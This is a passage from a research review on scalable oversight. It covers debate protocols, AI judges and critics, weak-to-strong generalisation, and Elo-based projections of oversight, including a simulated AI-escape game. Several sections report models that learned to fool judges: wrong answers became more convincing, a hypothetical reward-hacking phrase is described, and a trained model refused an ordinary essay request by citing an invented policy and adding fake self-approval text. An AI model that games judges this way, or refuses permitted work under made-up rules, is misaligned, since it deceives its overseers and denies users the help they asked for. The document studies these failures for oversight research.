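Sun and colleagues' explanation is that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one. A hard problem may need a longer or less obvious plan, but each step can still be of a familiar kind.

Another of their problems asks how many sides a regular polygon has if each interior angle is 6.5 times each exterior angle. The exterior angles of a polygon add up to 360 degrees, so the interior angles here add up to 6.5 × 360, or 2,340 degrees. The interior angles of a polygon with n sides also add up to (n − 2) × 180 degrees, so n is 15. A judge has to know these two facts and check the arithmetic, but doesn't have to think of combining the facts.

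Even reward models trained only on final results seem to learn some of this checking. Sun and colleagues found that the outcome model, which was trained to predict whether final answers were correct, agreed more closely with the process model's verdicts than with the answers' actual correctness. It may be easier to learn what a correct step looks like than to work out the answer and compare.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a model can learn to judge solutions without learning to produce them. It considers a language model that acts as its own judge, scoring a solution higher the more training has raised the model's probability of writing it. The paper proves that such a model can reliably score right solutions above wrong ones even if its probability of writing a right one grows by no more than a constant factor. If that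 factor were 10, a solution that the model wrote once in a billion attempts before training would still appear only once in 100 million afterwards. The theorem does not show that judging learned on easy problems will work on hard ones, and the paper's main subject is why this design of reward model generalises worse than another.

Judging loses much of its advantage when following the argument isn't enough. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that a judge who has to derive the answer independently has a much harder task than one who only has to spot a local mistake. A solution can be wrong because it leaves something out. Somebody counting the ways to seat guests at a table may overlook one arrangement, even though every line they write is true. This might help explain why Sun and colleagues' combined reward model generalised worst on counting and probability, and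 best on algebra and precalculus, but they did not test this explanation.

### Can debate improve a weak supervisor's labels?

Burns and colleagues trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on the results. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. This rose to nearly 80 per cent when the training also reinforced GPT-4's confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. But when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the larger models usually recovered only about 10 per cent. This was the task closest to judging, so the result suggests that training a strong judge on a weak one's verdicts may work poorly.

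*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes an attempt to improve the labels. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model debated each question for three turns. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the questions, debates and correct answers, and used it to label a second set of questions. They trained the larger model on those labels. In the full method, they averaged the labels of four weak models, each given different debates.

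On science questions, the performance gap recovered rose from 44 per cent without debate to 76.5 per cent with the full method, as accuracy rose from 91.5 to 92.6 per cent. Accuracy on the other three datasets rose by 0.6 or 0.7 points. A single weak model with debates improved the results by at most 0.2 points, so most of the benefit depended on combining four weak models. The 70 per cent recovery reported on the human preference dataset means very little, because the larger model scored only 50.8 per cent there even after training on correct labels, which is about what guessing would achieve.

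The weak models in this experiment were judges trained on debates, but the researchers did not divide the questions by difficulty. The final model's accuracy fell steadily as debates grew beyond three turns, apparently because the debaters could not handle the longer transcripts. If harder questions need longer debates, this could be a problem even for a judge whose reasoning generalises well.

### Newer verifiers and harder benchmarks

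Researchers have since tested verifiers on much harder maths, but few of the experiments isolate generalisation from easy problems to hard ones. *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, describes process reward models trained on 8,000 problems of mixed difficulty. The test included 3,400 cases, labelled by human experts, that ranged from grade-school to olympiad level. A verifier that scored well on the olympiad problems would show that it can judge hard solutions, but it may have learned to do so from the hard problems in its training set.

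*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports how well reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, judge olympiad-level solutions. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ had an F1 score of 65 when asked to identify the bad step, 51 when asked for a single yes or no, and 40 when asked for a verdict on every step. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored between 73 and 78 with the same three prompts. A drop in a judge's score on hard problems may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the judge's ability.

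*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training on problems whose answers are easy to verify with training on problems whose answers are hard to verify. When a program assigned the rewards, models trained on the hard-to-verify problems scored 35.7, compared with 39.6 for models trained on the easy-to-verify ones, because the program's rewards were less accurate on the hard-to-verify problems. When a trained language model assigned the rewards, the models trained on hard-to-verify problems scored higher, at 43.4 compared with 41.2. A trained judge can therefore give useful rewards on problems that a simple program can't check reliably. However, a problem whose answer is hard to verify need not be hard to solve, since a program may fail to recognise a correct formula written in an unusual form.

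### Has anyone trained a judge on easy debates and tested it on hard ones?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains debate judges on easy problems and tests them on hard ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, reviews earlier work on debate and mentions none, though its review is short and could have missed one.

The closest experiment is in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The task was the version of QuALITY in which the judge can't see the story. Each debater wrote one opening statement without seeing its opponent's. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the debaters, which were based on Claude 2, to win the judge's approval, while training the judge to predict the correct answers from the debaters' arguments. They used 1,586 questions for training and kept back 500 for testing.

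| Stage of training | Judge with arguments | Judge without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Step 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Step 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge that saw no arguments trained on the same questions but did not improve on new ones. The judge that saw arguments must therefore have learned something about assessing them that carried over to new stories. Training also made its accuracy depend less on which debater was more skilful, although a stronger dishonest debater still reduced it substantially. But the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge stays accurate on harder ones.

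Anthropic's update proposes a better test. After training the judge and debaters on several tasks, researchers would freeze the judge and choose a new task with known answers. They would then keep training the debaters on it and see whether the judge's verdicts became reliable. If the new task were also harder, this would directly test whether judges trained on easy problems stay accurate on hard ones, especially with the controls from the crossed design described earlier.

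Other debate experiments each lack part of this test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment that also used a trained judge on QuALITY and improved accuracy by about 4 per cent, again without moving to harder questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal, not whether the judge's training generalises. In one part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, people read a debate about one aspect of a scientific topic and then answered a question about another aspect. Their accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a clear improvement would have shown that people had learned about the topic, not that they had learned to judge debates.

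### What a deceptive debater would change

Most of the wrong solutions ranked by Sun and colleagues' reward models were failed attempts at a correct solution. A debater defending a wrong answer can instead look for the mistake that the judge is most likely to miss.

Suppose a judge misses 5 per cent of flawed arguments on easy questions and 15 per cent on hard ones. If nobody chooses the flaws to deceive it, its accuracy on wrong answers falls by ten points from easy questions to hard ones. Suppose instead that a debater can think of ten flawed arguments for each wrong answer, and has learned to predict which ones the judge will accept. If the judge's errors are independent, at least one of the ten will succeed on 40 per cent of the easy questions and 80 per cent of the hard ones, so accuracy falls by forty points.

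An honest opponent could reduce these figures by exposing the flaw. But the judge would then have to follow the objection and any reply, which may also be harder on a hard question. A reward model that has only scored single solutions has not been trained to do this. Checkability training exposes verifiers to deliberate deception, but the experiments so far have used only grade-school problems.

Sun and colleagues' experiments contain a mild form of this pressure. Best-of-n picks the solution with the highest score, which may be the one the judge overrates most, while weighted voting bases the decision on many solutions. Weighted voting worked better, and the researchers suspect that best-of-n was exploiting errors in the reward model.

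Training on easy debates could also teach a judge the wrong cues. Suppose that in easy debates the dishonest side usually runs out of replies first. A judge could score well by siding with whoever still has a reply, without learning to assess the replies. In a debate with an obfuscated argument, the honest debater may run out of replies first because it can't locate the flaw. The same cue would then lead the judge to accept the wrong answer.

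These problems may be worse outside maths and code. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that where there is no objective answer to check against, a model judge may be much worse at telling plausible or flattering arguments from sound ones. Researchers also have the fewest reliable labels in these subjects, even for easy questions.

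## Does debate help when the judge is less able than the debaters?

Debaters can help a judge that lacks a text by quoting it, but they have to help the judge reason if it already sees everything they see. Researchers have tested this with models prompted to debate but not trained on the judge's verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three datasets, only the debaters had an article about the question. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those six covered exam subjects, graduate-level science, maths, logic, common misconceptions, and university questions with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro and argued for three rounds.

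Judges did better with debate than with assigned consultancy. Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, so comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative. On the five text-only datasets with no hidden article, debate beat answering alone for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1). It lowered the accuracy of the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none.

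### When the opponent finds the flaw and the judge misses it

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Half were about logic puzzles that list facts and rules, such as "Fae is a cat", and ask whether a conclusion follows. In 11 of these 12 debates, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this information. Debate theory assumes that the judge can rule correctly once the debaters have found the disputed step, but here a judge as capable as the debaters could not.

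The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and the causes were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

Judges did about as well after one round of debate as after three. Asking them to reason in writing before the verdict either had no significant effect or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges who did this relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better arguments.

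Debate had a clearer advantage when the model could choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, an opponent had to argue for the other answer, and judges caught many more of the wrong choices but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. On the text-only questions with no hidden article, the model's choice was right 84 per cent of the time, so a judge who accepted right choices five percentage points less often would have to catch wrong ones 26 points more often to keep the same accuracy. Judges may have rejected some right choices because the opponent was forced to argue against them, and Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose their answers freely.

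### A critic that is allowed to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, describes an experiment that allows this freedom. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy, the critic, reads it and decides whether to agree. They then exchange two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this with open consultancy, which uses the same solution but no critic. The judge sees the full problem and the solution in both cases.

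The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The researchers tested five pairs of models and measured the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. One point in the last column is a hundredth of the macro-F1 scale.

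| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

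The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points, so the paper gives a range of 7 to 16 points. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than about three to five points, so debate may still have had a small effect in the bottom two rows.

Macro-F1 can favour a judge merely for giving a more even mix of verdicts, as a reader of a later post about the experiments objected. In reply, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gave accuracy figures, which also favour debate. For the larger Qwen pair on code, debate raised accuracy by 7.6 points. It raised balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, by 14.3 points. The proposer was right 73.7 per cent of the time. If a is the change in accuracy on right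 solutions and b the change on wrong ones, then

0.737a + 0.263b = 7.6 and (a + b) / 2 = 14.3,

which gives a ≈ 0 and b ≈ 28. Debate therefore cut the false positive rate by about 28 percentage points at almost no cost to right solutions. (The paper reports a fall of only 7.3 to 10.0 points for the three pairs that gained, but it appears to be counting wrong acceptances as a share of all solutions.)

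The critic made one judge, Claude Opus 4.5, less sceptical. This judge at first rejected many right solutions. When it could also see the critic's opening statement, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the right solutions and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

### When does a critic help?

The paper proposes that debate helps only if the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check.

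To test the first requirement, the researchers compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairs that gained from debate. It scored slightly lower than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pair. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

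For the second requirement, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the solution for itself:

| Debaters | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
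| gpt-oss-120B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. This looks like a failure of oversight, because the judge would have checked more without the critic.

But the experiment can't show that checking matters separately. The two pairs that failed one requirement also failed the other, and a judge has little to gain from a critic no better than itself, even if the judge checks carefully. Testing the requirements separately would take a pair in which the critic is much better than the judge but the judge doesn't check. Because there were only five pairs, the researchers present the condition as a hypothesis.

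### Did the judges check the critic or copy it?

In the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic came within three points of the critic's own. A judge would score about the same as a reliable critic whether it checked the critic carefully or copied it. In their later post, Elasky and colleagues write that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping", although the prompts told them to check. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong.

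Some of that drop may occur because the problems a good critic gets wrong tend to be harder. The high rates of checking don't rule out copying, because a judge can write out a check that simply reaches the critic's conclusion.

A developer who trusts the critic can benefit when the judge copies it, because the judge then gives a better model's verdicts. But debate is meant for cases where nobody knows which model to trust. The researchers neither told these critics to defend wrong verdicts nor rewarded them for deceiving the judge. The reader who questioned macro-F1 also argued that the method was more like a grader with extra steps than an adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

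The speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. The researchers therefore suggest a shorter procedure for scoring answers, in which one model answers, another criticises it once, and the judge decides. They leave open whether later speeches would be useful in training. In the theory of debate, the exchange should narrow the dispute, but there was no sign of this in these experiments.

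### How much depends on the comparison?

The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through its own example. When the researchers removed these and two related instructions, the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score in debate barely changed. So about half of debate's original 14-point gain over consultancy came from a prompt that made the judge worse at consultancy. In some debates where both models rightly agreed on a solution, the judge had overruled them with a counterexample it made up, often with arithmetic mistakes. The requirement that judges check claims is therefore incomplete, because a weak judge can make mistakes when checking.

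The simpler prompt had the opposite effect on the gpt-oss judge, lowering its scores in all four formats, partly because more of its verdicts could not be parsed. Debate had no significant advantage for that pair with either prompt.

The researchers also replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that was debating. With the original prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. With the simpler prompt it was 1.9 points, which could be chance. The stronger judge did better in consultancy, but debate scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 with either judge and either prompt. Switching the smaller judge from consultancy to debate thus raised scores about as much as replacing it with the stronger model.

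Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain on code. Adding a second consultant with its own solution made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

Faulty answer keys can also make debate look worse. In the team's earlier experiments on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, judges who watched a debate accepted 90 per cent of the solutions that the benchmark marked wrong, compared with 30 per cent for judges who saw only a solution. The researchers traced this to errors in the benchmark. One task was to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both ends. Both debaters produced ten values for 1 to 10 January and the judge approved, but the benchmark's test accepted only nine. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

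### What happened when the researchers added maths?

The May paper left out maths because the marking compared only final answers. In a trial debate, the critic approved a proof-like solution whose final answer, 300, was wrong. In another, the final answer was right, but the critic accepted the crucial step without checking it. A program that compares final answers would mark the second solution correct and give the critic full credit.

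The June version of the post added more than 700 competition problems for each of three pairs, with corrected answers for one of the three sources. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores:

| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

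Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes for debate, for a total of five successes in eight combinations of task and models. But in all three rows, judges did worse with consultancy than when they saw the solution with no defence, because the consultants persuaded them to accept wrong solutions. Compared with showing the solution alone, debate helped only the larger Qwen pair, by about five points. It made no difference to the gpt-oss judge and made the smallest judge do worse.

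In the puzzle experiments and for the larger Qwen pair on code, by contrast, judges did 15 to 19 points better with debate than with the solution alone. This is good evidence that a critic can help a weaker judge for some tasks and models, but a gain over consultancy doesn't prove that the critic helped.

The judge and critic in every pair also came from the same model family. The judge may find a related model's arguments easier to follow, but the two may also share blind spots, and the critic may then approve mistakes the judge would miss. Elasky and colleagues think shared blind spots are the more likely effect and planned to test critics from other families.

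### How does success change as the gap widens?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to measure how far a weaker overseer can fall behind. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They rate players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

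1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

The researchers rate each model separately as Guard and as Houdini. They compare these ratings with the model's general ability, which they estimate from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model can play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when greater ability no longer helps.

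In Engels and colleagues' version of debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. On questions about common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat, which Engels and colleagues expected because the debaters oppose each other. But in a game where the Houdini hides malicious behaviour in a program, general ability raised the Houdini's rating faster than the Guard's. The debate result is encouraging because, on this evidence, more capable debaters don't overwhelm a fixed judge. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, though the trend was unclear on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

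Engels and colleagues then calculate what would happen if developers worked upwards in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and the chain succeeds only if every step does. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate these success rates with the best number of steps:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden enemy among the players) | 13.5% |
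| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI system's escape in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate's lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge who tossed a coin would get half of all debates right, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games. On these estimates, debate is less than two percentage points better than chance at a 400-point gap.

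That figure is a projection, because Engels and colleagues did not run a chain of debates. They assumed that every model falls on the fitted lines, that skill never levels off and that the steps are independent. Their Elo ratings summarise how often one tested model beat another at a particular game, which is useful for comparing games. But Chatbot Arena partly measures what people like, so a 400-point gap there doesn't always mean the same difference in reasoning ability. Judges with more general ability did better on QuALITY and on logic puzzles, but hardly any better on a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles.

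*Confirmation bias* points out that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so more capable judges may have earned higher ratings because they knew more of the answers rather than because they judged better.

### Do people do better than deferring to the model?

*Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports two studies of people overseeing a model that is usually right. The researchers told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers.

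In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's original answer was right on three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the model's original answers.

Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both options, much like a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. Those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern with AI judges in open debate, except that their judges also became less likely to accept right answers.

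Participants overcame the model's original error in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer by itself. In 40, participants found contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways. *Confirmation bias* warns that this approach would probably fail against a model that could keep its answers consistent.

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one. All saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75 per cent of the time. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to research. For a Lojban translation of "I could do nothing but cry", GPT-4 suggested looking up the two words that differed between the options.

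The list did not help. People who received it were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who had only the model's answer. Ten people who did their research without AI help also averaged 73 per cent, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. This group is too small to show that people do better without AI, especially as two of its other members scored only 50 and 58 per cent.

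More worryingly, participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. They seem to have treated evidence for any part of its reasoning as evidence for its conclusion. Offering one group 15 dollars for each correct answer did not prevent this. An opponent who points to evidence against the answer might prevent it, but the lists contained only suggested questions, and experts thought only about 40 per cent of these were likely to help.

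These studies also make Bowman and colleagues' earlier result look less impressive. They found that participants using a model beat both the model alone and unaided people on exam questions, and they credited careful questioning. A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* found that participants did worse on these questions when the conversation went beyond one exchange. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Someone who knew 30 answers out of 100 and deferred to a model that was right on 66 per cent of the others would score 76 per cent, close to the participants' 75 per cent. This strategy doesn't require spotting the model's mistakes, and it no longer beats the model once the model knows everything the person knows.

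In 2025, the researchers knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. An October 2026 study with human judges gives its main finding in its title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. If people do use debates better than weak models do, experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate can help people. Those experiments also leave out the human tendency to trust a system that is usually right.

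### Harder questions or only weaker judges?

Most of these experiments vary the judge but not the difficulty of the questions. Kenton and colleagues compared four judges on the same questions, and list moving from easy tasks to hard ones as future work. The experiment that swapped the larger Qwen pair's judge used the same 976 problems throughout. Comparing its code results with the puzzle results doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty either, because both the task and the models changed.

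Testing debate with a weaker judge is an imperfect substitute for testing it on harder questions. A small model may fail on an easy problem because it makes an arithmetic error that a better model would avoid. A careful expert may fail on a problem at the edge of current knowledge because no available argument breaks the answer into steps that anyone can check. The Elo formula can't distinguish these cases because it contains only the difference between two ratings.

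Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13 per cent of the puzzles, yet its macro-F1 reached 0.91 when it judged debates about them. The rule for turning one grid into another may be hard to find, but a judge can test a proposed rule on the examples in the puzzle. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help with problems that are hard to solve, but it provides little evidence about problems whose answers are hard to check.

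Harder questions could also weaken the critic. If debate helps only when the critic judges better than the judge does, it should help most on questions of intermediate difficulty, and little on easy questions that both get right or on questions so hard that both are guessing. *Confirmation bias* cites evidence that critics may reach their limit early, since language models often fail to refute subtly wrong programs even for problems they can solve themselves. To find that limit, researchers would have to keep the judge and critic the same and measure debate's benefit on progressively harder questions, because changing only the judge can't reveal it.

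## Do arguments stay legible when models are trained to win the judge over?

Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. studied debaters that were prompted to argue but not trained to win the judge's verdict. Training a model on a judge's verdicts makes the judge's task harder, because it reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including arguments the judge accepts by mistake.

Suppose a judge approves any proof that contains the words "by a well-known theorem", and that one wrong proof in a thousand happens to contain them. A test on ordinary proofs would hardly reveal this weakness, since it adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to the false positive rate. But a model trained on the judge's verdicts earns full reward whenever it writes the phrase. It may learn to reward hack by putting the phrase in every proof, and the judge would then accept all of them. We can't predict this from the judge's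 test score, because the test used arguments unlike those the trained model writes.

Human judges are vulnerable too. Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval can teach a model to write convincing answers that are factually wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave a more hopeful result for debate, but its debaters had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether debate trains a model to give right answers.

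### More convincing but no more correct

The problem is easiest to see when the model has no opponent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school maths problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct answers. Training made the model more likely to give answers like those it had approved and less likely to give answers like those it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure the result.

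After two rounds of training, the judge approved 94 per cent of the answers, up from 72 per cent, but only about 20 per cent were correct, much the same as before. The wrong answers had become more convincing to the judge. Those it approved were shorter on average than before training, and tidy apart from their faulty arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed.

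The judge's approval rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. With 20 per cent of the answers right, the gap could be at most 80 percentage points, and it reached 74. On a related set of problems where the model could write out its reasoning, it began with 84 per cent right, and the gap after training was 9 points. The risk is therefore greatest on problems the model usually gets wrong, which is also where developers most need a reliable judge.

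Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. But the pattern also appeared on programming problems with full reasoning and no training. Zhou sampled 16 programs for each problem and selected one that the judge approved, if any. The judge's approval rate exceeded the programs' success rate by 20 percentage points when there was one program to choose from and by 59 when there were 16. The share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

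Other judges also fell for the mistakes that the maths training had produced. These are the shares of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of Zhou's three runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

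Training the model against the unanimous verdict of three judges didn't help. The panel's false positive rate rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in training, accepted 85 per cent of wrong answers, up from 56 per cent.

Making the judge write down its own answer before it assessed the model's did help. When Zhou only told the judge to recompute the answer as it checked, it still accepted 72 per cent of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 1.2 per cent when it had to write its own answer first. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7 per cent here.

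This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem, and scalable oversight cannot rely on having one. On the programming problems, committing first cut the excess approval from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the excess rose from 59 to 64 points. Zhou did not test debate but suggests that an opponent who exposes errors could complement the remedy.

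### A judge that reasons before it scores

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason in writing before scoring are harder to exploit. They used general requests, such as essays, whose quality no program can check. In place of correct answers, they used scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard". They trained smaller judges to predict these scores, which ran from 0 to 9, then trained other models to get high scores from those judges, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

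When models were trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning, their scores from those judges climbed towards the maximum, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Models trained against reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from both their judges and gpt-oss-120b.

This difference was hard to predict from the judges' test results. On ordinary answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that did reason scored 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement.

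When the researchers read the highest-scoring answers, they found that one of the models had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b too. One user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. The model refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade it to write essays or personal development plans. It then added a fake end-of-response line and a note praising the refusal as correct. The researchers inspected 100 of its answers and found this strategy throughout. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against this, but it still failed to detect the trick.

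The same answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 judges a public benchmark called Arena-Hard by comparing two answers to the same request. On creative writing, it preferred the deceptive model's answers to those of the comparison model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90 per cent of the time. This ranked the deceptive model, which has 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.5.

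If Liu and colleagues hadn't read the answers, they would have seen only that the model's scores improved with a training judge, a stronger judge and a separate benchmark. The reasoning judges had learned partly by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may have copied its blind spots, and a model that fooled them would also fool gpt-oss-120b. Models trained against reasoning judges that hadn't imitated gpt-oss-120b scored badly with it, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't test the explanation directly.

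### Adding an opponent

Maths problems don't need a gold-standard judge because their answers are known. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper published in August 2026, used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One model acted as both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which read the solution and argued against it. A judge then decided whether the solver's final answer was right.

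The debating model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the held-out problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below this but soon passed it.

For each debate, the judge gave eight independent verdicts. The solver's reward was the share that accepted its solution, and the critic's was the remainder. If six of the eight did, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training did not use the correct answers.

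The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the baseline, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the other, a program rewarded correct final answers, which gave an approximate upper limit on what training on a judge's rewards could achieve.

In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, as measured by the Matthews correlation. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher:

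| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7,

or about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on verified answers.

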